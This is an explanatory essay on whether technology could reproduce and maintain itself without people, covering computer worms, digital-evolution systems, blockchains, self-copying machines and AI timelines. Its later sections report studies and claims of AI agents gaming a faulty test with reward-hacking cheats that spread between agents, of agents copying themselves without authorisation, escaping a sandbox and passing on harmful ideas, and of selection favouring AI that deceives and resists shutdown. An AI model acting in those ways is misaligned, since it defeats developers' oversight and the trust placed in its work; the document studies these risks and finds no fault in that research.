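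Worms therefore copy themselves independently. Selection does not need people either, because a variant that gets into more computers leaves more copies whether or not anyone wants it to. Worms are weaker on variation. The Conficker Working Group's *Lessons Learned* (2010) counts five variants of the Conficker worm. The second could also spread on USB drives, but only because its programmers had added that ability.

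Some malicious programs do change automatically. In 2006, a worm called Stration changed through a program that its creators ran on their own servers. The program produced new variants, at its peak as often as every 30 minutes, and infected computers downloaded them. The worm would have stopped changing as soon as its creators switched off the servers. Some viruses scramble their own code to avoid detection, but each copy is scrambled afresh, so improvements don't build up over generations.

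Inherited changes occasionally happen by accident. In 2012 the security company Bitdefender reported that viruses had infected some worms, which then carried the viruses along when they spread. It found about 40,000 such combinations in a sample of 10 million malicious files, or 0.4%. This variation has no designer, but it joins two finished programs and does not gradually improve either.

Novella asked whether computer viruses could evolve without human brains or AI, and biologists who study evolving programs have mostly answered no. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), describes viruses and worms as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, by Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), agrees that computer viruses mutate only when someone intervenes.

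Worms also do nothing to maintain the computers they run on. If people disappeared but the electricity stayed on, and a tenth of the remaining computers failed each year, a worm that started on a billion computers would be down to its last one after about 200 years. But most of the electricity would fail much sooner.

### Evolution in Tierra

Ray thought that worms could not evolve because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not work. In the early 1990s he created Tierra, a simulated computer whose language tolerates such changes better. The language has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address.

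Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a typical run of Tierra, which begins with one 80-instruction program, the ancestor, in a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The ancestor finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. After about 400,000 steps there are about 375 copies, and the memory is 80% full. Tierra then starts deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that make many errors.

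Tierra also flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error. This error rate is far below Eigen's limit of about 2.3 harmful errors per copy for a program with a tenfold advantage.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One kind arose when a single flipped bit in the ancestor turned the marker for its copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The altered program measured its length as 45 instructions and left the copying routine out of its offspring. Those offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allows programs to run one another's code, so they used their neighbours' copying routines. Ray (1996) later explained in *parasites* that such programs could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

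The 79-instruction hosts that evolved next resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could evade this resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processing time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. Their descendants included 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to similar ones, and 27-instruction programs that exploited this cooperation. All this evolved over about a billion steps without Ray designing any of it.

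But the novelty did not last. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of 26 types of program from a run of 6 billion steps. He estimated how much of each program's code affected its behaviour, so that useless instructions would not count. The longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor contained about 70 instructions' worth of information, while the last type to appear contained about 26. A follow-up, *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, found no open-ended growth either. It suggests that future work measure the whole community of programs, because on Earth the growth in complexity is much clearer in ecosystems than in individual organisms.

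Replicators such as influenza can be independent without becoming more complex. The levelling off still matters because a program that left Tierra would have to cope with problems that Ray had removed, such as finding a computer to run on. Ray later ran a version across a network of real computers, hoping that a richer environment would produce more complex programs. According to Standish, it had not done so by the time he wrote.

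### What Avida shows about worms

Avida, a later system based on similar ideas, gives programs extra processing time for solving logic problems. Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but not solve any of the problems. The hardest problem, called EQU, was to compare two 32-bit strings and mark every position where they matched. The programs had only one logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times.

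When Lenski and colleagues rewarded eight simpler functions as well as EQU, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of 50 did when the researchers rewarded only EQU, even though those populations tried a larger number of different programs. Selection could preserve the simpler functions that EQU builds on only if they were useful in themselves. In one population, however, EQU depended on the mutation just before it, which had more than halved the program's fitness.

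This result suggests a second reason why worms do not evolve, besides brittle code. A worm that can no longer enter updated computers needs a new way in, and a partly complete method does not get it into any of them. If it needed one particular sequence of 20 bytes, a random guess would be right about once in 10^48 attempts. Many sequences may work, but selection cannot guide a worm towards any of them unless the intermediate steps help it to spread.

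Avida also depends on people for part of its selection, because the experimenters choose the tasks and the rewards. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* mentions the criticism that Avida needs these tasks to stop evolution from stagnating.

A newer family of simulations seems to avoid stagnation. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) describes patterns that compete for space on a grid. A fixed formula gives each pattern an essentially arbitrary score, and the pattern with the higher score copies itself over the other. A larger pattern can always have a better score, so there is no highest score to reach. Horiguchi and Sayama report unbounded growth in complexity, but they measure complexity by pattern size. Larger patterns may not be more complex, since Tierra's programs grew longer without becoming more complex in Standish's sense. Researchers still have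 no agreed definition of open-ended evolution, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) points out.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a program someone had written to copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code. Its simulation started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with only ten commands. In each round, the simulation paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for up to about 8,000 steps and split it in two again. A program could overwrite itself and its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so.

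Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, and did so about as often without random mutations. In another 1,000 runs, they took over within the first 128 rounds only three times, so the successful programs were rarely there from the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arose mainly because the programs modified themselves and one another.

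Some of the same researchers later weakened that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that can recognise a self-copying program before it spreads. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first one:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Programs that run in pairs and modify each other | 5 million |
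| Random bytes, in the proportions that the paired programs tend to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands or the number 64 | 94,000 |

The last mixture works so well partly because the number 64 helps a program place its copy one program length away. Knierim and colleagues chose it because they knew what a self-copying program needs, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the paired programs. Still, the comparison shows that interaction is not an especially good way to find self-copying programs. Interaction is necessary for them to spread, because a program on its own has nothing to overwrite.

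The choice of language matters even more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write was 60 bytes long. No self-copying program arose even after the simulation had run programs billions of times, although a handwritten one often took over when they added it. Copying seems to begin easily in languages where short self-copying programs are common, and it is people who choose those languages.

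Self-copying also arises in the machine code of a real processor, the Z80 from 1976. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 524,288 random Z80 programs, each 32 bytes long. The first successful self-copiers needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. Programs that used the Z80's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory later replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying and survived mutations better. Many used the remaining bytes to solve mathematical problems, which gave them more chances to reproduce.

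This is evidence against Ray's suspicion that the machine languages of real computers could not support much evolution. But 32-byte programs in a simulation face no passwords, security updates or antivirus software. Cicala and colleagues chose the problems, as Avida's researchers had, and programs solved the hardest ones only if they could occasionally mix with others working on easier ones.

Programs in all these worlds copy, vary and compete, but they cannot affect their own upkeep. For example, nothing a program does in Tierra changes the chance of a power cut. Selection therefore cannot favour programs that keep the computer running, however long the simulation lasts.

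### Blockchains and paid upkeep

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers store and update under fixed rules. Bitcoin, the first widely used one, began in January 2009. Computers compete to add the next block of transactions, and about every ten minutes one succeeds and earns new bitcoins for its owner. The reward was 50 bitcoins at first and has been 3.125 since April 2024.

Unlike a program in Tierra, Bitcoin affects its own upkeep, because under its rules people earn bitcoin by providing computers and electricity. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power within a few months, but miners elsewhere had replaced it by around the end of the year without anyone having to organise the effort. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle has called Bitcoin a new form of life that stays alive by paying people.

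The best argument for counting this as independence is that living things also give something in return for services. Nobody considers flowers less alive because they give bees nectar for carrying pollen. Bitcoin also does not depend on any particular person, so no one can end it by resigning.

An independent replicator has to survive without people, and Bitcoin could not, because its payments work only if people want bitcoins. Grain gives farmers a similar incentive to grow wheat, but the wheat at Rothamsted could not thrive without them. Incentives can make a replicator very hard to get rid of without making it independent.

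Bitcoin does not evolve by itself either. Its computers reject any block that breaks the rules, which keeps the copies accurate but removes the variation that selection would need. Programmers create new versions by changing the software, as they did with Litecoin in 2011 and Bitcoin Cash in 2017, and people decide which version to use.

### Machines that build machines

A replicator that did not rely on people for upkeep would need machines that could make more machines. Von Neumann showed that such machines are logically possible. His design is a pattern on a grid of cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states. A constructor reads a coded description of the whole machine and builds what it describes. The machine then copies the description and gives the copy to its offspring. A change in the description therefore affects the offspring and passes to later generations, as a mutation in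 DNA does. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) adds that Christopher Langton later found much simpler patterns that reproduce.

A physical machine must make its parts or get them from elsewhere. Engineers measure its closure as the share of its parts that it can make itself, either by number or by mass, and the two figures can be very different. A computer chip is a tiny part of a factory's mass, but the factory may not work without it.

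The RepRap project, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, developed a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. In 2008 a RepRap printer printed parts for a second one, which began printing parts for a third within minutes of being assembled. Early models could make about half of their parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors and electronics and assembled the printers.

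Bowyer intended this dependence. He compared the printer to a flower that rewards insects, because people would help it reproduce in return for the useful things it printed. His team estimated that there were about 4,500 RepRap machines after two and a half years. The design also changed as users shared improvements, but people made and chose those changes, as they did with Butler's clocks and pipes.

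*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes a much more ambitious system, a factory on the Moon that nobody has built. It would begin with 100 tonnes of equipment. Robots would mine lunar soil, extract materials from it, make parts and assemble a second factory within a year. The designers thought that 90% to 96% closure was realistic. The remaining parts, which they compared to vitamins, would come from Earth and would include chips, bearings and precision instruments.

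Even at 96% closure, such a system could not replicate without supplies from Earth. Each new 100-tonne factory would need 4 tonnes from Earth. If the number of factories doubled every year, there would be 1,024 after ten years, and Earth would have sent about 4,100 tonnes. If Earth sent only 4 tonnes a year, there would be 11 factories after ten years. If Earth sent nothing, the first factory would remain the only one, and it would stop working when its chips failed.

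The last few per cent are hard because the machines that make difficult parts contain difficult parts themselves. The most advanced machines for printing patterns on chips have about 100,000 parts, including extremely accurate mirrors and lasers. Adding one to the lunar factory would let it make a missing part, but the factory would then have to make the printing machine's parts too, and the tools for making those. Chip factories also need extremely pure materials, which would require more specialised equipment.

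A self-copying factory could use simpler chips than those that run modern AI. The Z80 processor has about 8,500 transistors, compared with tens of billions in a modern AI chip. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage. He relied on silicon wafers and second-hand laboratory equipment that other people had made, so his garage was far from producing everything it needed. But his success suggests that the smallest factory able to make its own control chips could be much simpler than the factories that make today's most advanced chips.

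### Search and recommendation systems

Search engines and recommendation systems are a borderline case because most of them now contain learned models. Google's original 1998 ranking formula had no learned model. It gave a page a high score if many other pages linked to it, and counted links from high-scoring pages more heavily. Google added a learned model to its search engine in 2015, and by 2016 YouTube was using neural networks to recommend videos. On the strict reading of "non-AI", only the older systems qualify.

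In a passage quoted in *Memes and the Singularity*, Blackmore pointed out that search results go to other programs, even viruses, as well as to people. In December 2004, for example, the Santy worm used Google to find websites to infect, until Google blocked its searches. Google's results helped Santy copy itself without anyone reading them, but Santy did not change in any useful way from one copy to the next.

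Link farms came closer to evolution. These were large groups of web pages that linked to one another to raise their search rankings. Programs often wrote the pages, and the ranking formula selected among them. But people ran the farms to make money, and they kept or copied the designs that brought in visitors.

Recommendation systems use records of what people click on and how long they watch to choose which videos to show. A learned model can find patterns that no engineer put into it, but its data comes from human attention. If everyone stopped watching, the system would get no new data for ranking one video above another. This supports Novella's objection to Blackmore's Google example.

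If programs made the videos and other programs watched them, the recommendation system would spread whichever videos those programs watched most. Copying, variation and selection could then continue without human creators or viewers, as long as someone paid for the electricity. The company running the platform would have good reason to stop this, since advertisers do not want to pay for views from programs.

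### Principle or engineering

The table uses the tests from the previous section. "Yes" means that the process can continue without people, at least while the hardware works.

| Candidate | Copying | Variation | Selection | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker and similar worms | Yes | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avida | Yes | Yes | Partly, people set the rewards | No |
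| *Computational Life* programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bitcoin | Yes | No | No | No, but it pays people |
| RepRap printers | No, people assemble them | No | No | No |
| NASA's lunar factory (never built) | Planned, with parts from Earth | Not planned | Not planned | Planned, with parts from Earth |
| Search without learned models | Yes | Mostly people | Partly | No |

Tierra and the *Computational Life* programs lack only upkeep. The best reason to think engineers could supply it is that bacteria meet all four requirements without intelligence. They make their own parts from simple chemicals, so no law of nature forbids a physical system that does this. Von Neumann's design shows that machines face no logical obstacle either.

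The world's industry also makes all its own equipment, with some human labor. Engineers could therefore start with existing machines and automate the jobs people still do. They have already automated some of the relevant work. Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory in which robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision.

Living cells can copy designed information without factories. In 2010 Craig Venter's laboratory designed a bacterial genome on a computer, added coded names and quotations to it, and put the finished DNA into a cell. The cell's descendants copied the quotations every time they divided, so digital information spread without a computer. But the quotations did nothing to help the bacteria, so mutations would eventually garble them. The rest of the genome could evolve, but only as genes do, so it is an example of Blackmore's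 first replicator, not her third.

The argument that technology without AI is limited in principle starts with unforeseen faults. An ordinary program can deal only with situations that its programmers allowed for, at least in general terms. If an automatic industry had 10,000 kinds of essential machine, and each kind developed an unforeseen fault once a century, the industry would face about two new faults a week. Spare machines would delay the problem, but they would often have the same fault.

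Bacteria survive unforeseen problems because there are so many of them. A millilitre of culture can hold a billion cells. With one mutation in every thousand divisions, one round of division produces about a million mutants, and it does not matter if nearly all of them fail. NASA's factory, doubling every year, would take 30 years to reach a billion copies, which would together weigh 100 billion tonnes. Factories are too large and reproduce too slowly to find repairs by blind trial and error, so something has to work out most of the repairs before the machines fail, and at present people do that work.

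This argument leaves open the possibility that technology without AI could become independent. Engineers could make the machines smaller, simpler and more numerous, as bacteria are, or design an industry that needs far fewer kinds of parts. The shortfall therefore seems to be an engineering problem, but nobody has shown how to solve it with ordinary software, and copying programs faster would not help.

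## How the arrival date of AI changes the answer about replicators

Novella suspected that his two questions were linked. If true AI is a long way off, ordinary technology has more time to become independent of people, but perhaps nothing short of true AI can do so. The argument for that second possibility has four steps:

1. An independent replicator needs copying, variation, selection and upkeep that all continue without people.
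2. Technology without general intelligence can meet some of these requirements.
3. It cannot supply its own power, chips and repairs, or at least not soon.
4. Independent replicators will therefore not exist until AI can do physical work.

The first step is true by definition, and Tierra supports the second. The third step is much more doubtful.

### Whether upkeep needs general intelligence

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone on Planned Obsolescence that is close to an independent replicator: a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build new data centres. The AI would have to find substitutes as materials ran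 short. Today's AI is nowhere near this. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone now would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants.

Bacteria are the most serious challenge to the third step, because they maintain themselves without intelligence. But they evolved over billions of years, and nobody knows how to design a machine like them. Designing one might take a great deal of intelligence, even though it would need none to run. Cotra thinks AI might eventually run inside microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon, but she expects AI to invent them.

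Human engineers could also invent self-maintaining machines if they had enough time. The third step is therefore a claim about speed, and it gets weaker the later true AI arrives. Engineers are very unlikely to build such a machine without AI if AI arrives in five years, but they might if it takes a century.

A more familiar route is to automate today's industry with specialised machines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee expects such machines to do 95% to 99% of most jobs, with people doing the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AI running. If the number is 50 million and machines take over 99% of their work, 500,000 people will still be essential, many of them at specific sites such as a mine in Chile. The remaining 1% of the work consists largely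 of varied and unexpected tasks, for which general ability matters most.

Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers know many things that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could relearn the rest by experiment. An AI that had to relearn chipmaking after people were gone would have to finish before its existing chips failed, so it would be much safer if AI were already doing the work.

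### How long independence might lag behind true AI

Independence requires deployment as well as ability, so it could come later than true AI. A system can qualify as a SAR or a TED-AI without doing any physical work. A system that met the definition of HLMI could do every necessary job, but people might not yet have given it those jobs. Cotra doubts that the AI industry would take more than a couple of years to adopt such a system.

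She thought in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. He bases these estimates partly on delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but have not done so, and partly on the slow expansion of self-driving cars.

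Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also need to become more dexterous, more durable and easier to repair.

In a rough calculation, poor durability delays robot self-sufficiency by about six years. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year, that production doubles annually, and that self-sufficiency needs 10 million working robots. If each robot lasts a year, factories must make 10 million a year, which takes ten years to reach. If each lasts only a week, they must make 520 million a year, which takes nearly 16 years, provided that production can keep doubling for that long. Lee's median of 50 years must reflect other obstacles too, such as dexterity and missing knowledge.

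### If true AI arrives within a few years

If the AI Futures Project is right that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, AI will overtake other technology before that technology can replicate independently. Computer worms still need programmers to improve them, and the programs in Tierra cannot repair the power stations they depend on. Both limitations are unlikely to change in a few years.

AI could still produce a replicator that contains no AI. If AI systems designed a machine like a bacterium, its descendants could go on reproducing without a learned model. Novella wondered whether ordinary technology could become independent of people. In this case it would have, but only because true AI had come first.

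AI that maintained and copied itself would meet Blackmore's definition of a treme, but it might not evolve by blind trial and error. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its development to natural selection when it could plan each improvement. An AI might even prevent variation, for example by checking every copy against the original so that its goals never changed. Such an AI would copy and maintain itself without people, but its copies would vary too little for selection to have much effect.

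This argument is more convincing for one AI than for many. An AI could choose its own changes without controlling which of its competitors survived, just as a company can plan its products but not the market. If many AIs competed for chips and power, those that copied themselves most successfully would become common, even if every change had been deliberate.

### If true AI takes decades

The median LEAP expert expects AGI by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. On that timeline, people would keep supplying electricity and chips for decades while partial AI spread and improved. Copying, variation and selection could become independent of people during that time, but replicators would still need people for upkeep.

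Partial AI could help most by supplying variation, which computer worms lack. A language model can rewrite a program so that it still works, instead of changing it at random, and can try to find a new way into a computer. Novella made a similar point in *Evolving AI* (2026), writing that bacteria have to wait for a lucky mutation, while AI systems could create the change they need and pass on what they had learned.

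In tests such as RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, AI models succeeded at many of the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, but could not yet reliably complete the whole process. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite later experiments in which AI made unauthorised copies of itself by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

A copied AI would need computing power, which it could steal, as worms do, or rent with money it earned. If an agent earned 10% more each month than its servers cost and spent the surplus on more copies, the number of copies would double in a little over seven months. Like Bitcoin, such an agent would pay for its upkeep but not be independent, because it would still need customers and people to run the data centres.

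### Cheating that spread between AI agents

AI agents also copy behaviour from one another. The clearest evidence is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

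Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The file was empty in the first round, but 33% of the agents cheated anyway. A follow-up traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

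Later experiments changed one feature at a time:

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file | 96% | 44% with none |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% | 96% without the note |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% | None |
| A new problem with an empty file, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after an empty file |
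| The same, but for a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |
| A network of 256 agents, with a neighbour who cheated | 44% | 2% with no such neighbour |

The results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The networks come closest to showing a replicator. In each one, Vaid set up one agent to cheat and 64 to be honest, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of the 64 that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, growing by about 40% a round. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

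But much of this cheating did not come from the planted agent. In the first of those rounds, 11% of the 191 other agents cheated, or about 21 per network, while the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. When the networks worked on their other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

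Behaviour clearly passed from machine to machine, but it is less clear that the agents copied information. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. The first cheat may only have triggered the second, as one person's laughter triggers another's in Sperber's example. The content of the cheat mattered to some extent, since agents were much more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat written by another agent (48 of 84) than one written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

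For the cheats to evolve, differences between them would also have to persist from copy to copy and make some more successful than others. Vaid did not trace lines of descent to check for this. The models' weights stayed fixed, and the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent received only notes. People also planted the first cheat in most experiments and ran the computers throughout.

### Ideas that ask to be copied

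In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a meme. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that makes an AI agent pass it on. They gave one to a single agent in a team of six assigned to write software, and allowed that agent only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if it later promoted the idea in its own memory file.

One of these ideas was a deep concern for whales. In a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the infected agent asked the others about their "last breach", and several of them then planned a project to preserve whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less well. For example, a belief in AI supremacy infected Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also tended to die out when they had to pass through one agent to reach the rest, and adding a short warning to an agent's instructions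 made that agent almost immune.

These ideas can persist in files after an agent's context has been wiped, so there is a stronger case that they are being copied than there is for the cheats. Variation and selection still depended on the experimenters. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model rewrite the starting instructions, scored each version by how well it spread, and kept improving the best ones. They conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

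### Whether AI is evolving or being bred

Whole AI models can also have descendants. Developers copy a model, change it, and abandon or build on the result. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these lines of models have heredity, variation and differences in reproduction, the basic conditions for natural selection. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the process comparable to evolution in the wild.

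Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI will have more options. It will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Companies that check every decision will lose to those that do not. Over many generations, Hendrycks expects the most successful AI to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off, even though nobody wanted those traits.

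Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets the minimum conditions for natural selection, but dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Engineers built GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Engineers also make large, planned changes and borrow ideas from rival models, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes inherited from parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traces the family trees of about two million models shared online, likewise finds that mutation is "fast and directed".

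Competition does not always favour dangerous products. Airlines compete, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish airlines for accidents. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it went feral, meaning that it reproduced without human supervision and began to evolve blindly.

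In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. But according to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they thought the comparison with farm animals was too reassuring. Breeding cows for milk or dogs for their coats doesn't make the animals harder to control, but breeding AI for intelligence might. Anyone can also copy and change an openly published model, so many people with different aims are doing the selecting.

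Boudry replies that breeding by many breeders is still breeding, and that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak because nothing a chess program learns would help it escape, whereas an AI's skill at programming and persuasion would.

In July, Müller and colleagues added that developers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. He also argued that deception by a deployed model differs from deception in nature because it doesn't affect how many times the model is copied.

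A model whose fault does not show up in testing is more likely to be released and to become the starting point for the next model. Something similar happened in rice fields, where farmers pulled up the weeds they recognised and the surviving weeds came to look more and more like rice. The farmers' own selection produced the opposite of what they wanted. This took many generations, though, and language models have had few so far.

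For now, Boudry and Friederich's description is the better one. People decide which models to train, release and build on, so selection does not yet meet the test for independence. That could change without any advance in general intelligence if a model that could copy itself escaped and its copies kept running. A reader commenting on Boudry's July reply argued that OpenAI's agents had already blurred the line when they broke out of a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents did escape, but by the reader's own account the sandboxes they set up were short-lived, and a feral population would also have to keep reproducing.

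Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear eventually, by accident or because someone releases it. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to remove such AI would favour the copies best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry and Müller's group both want to prevent the release of self-replicating agents.

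Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. One possible measurement is R, the average number of successors each copy produces when nobody is deliberately helping the AI to spread. An R above one would mean that the AI had gone feral, but it would still depend on people to run the power stations.

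### If people merge with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI by 2045. In *Memes and the Singularity*, Novella notes that this would complicate his question, because human brains "may never be fully out of the loop".

Some biologists take a version of this idea seriously. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on the combination. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, compares this to the origin of complex cells and describes people's growing dependence on AI as an early sign of it.

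Mitochondria pass from mother to child inside the egg, so they reproduce together with the rest of the cell, but a child would not inherit a brain implant. Someone would have to manufacture and fit a new one, and its software could spread to people unrelated to the first user. Even people who relied completely on such implants would carry two replicators with separate lines of descent, unless the two began to reproduce as a unit.

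Whether technology would then be independent of people depends more on who counts as a person than on the technology itself. Technology that needs people with implants is not independent if they count as people, no matter how little of their thinking is biological. If only people without implants count, technology could become independent simply because everyone had an implant.

A clearer test of independence is whether the machines could continue to copy and maintain themselves if every biological brain stopped working. If they could not, people would still be necessary, even if machines did nearly all the thinking. The test works at any stage of a gradual merger and does not require deciding when a person has become a machine.

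Machines could also make all the decisions while depending on people for physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI uses cameras and earpieces to tell people exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people. The AI would control the power stations only as long as people kept coming to work.
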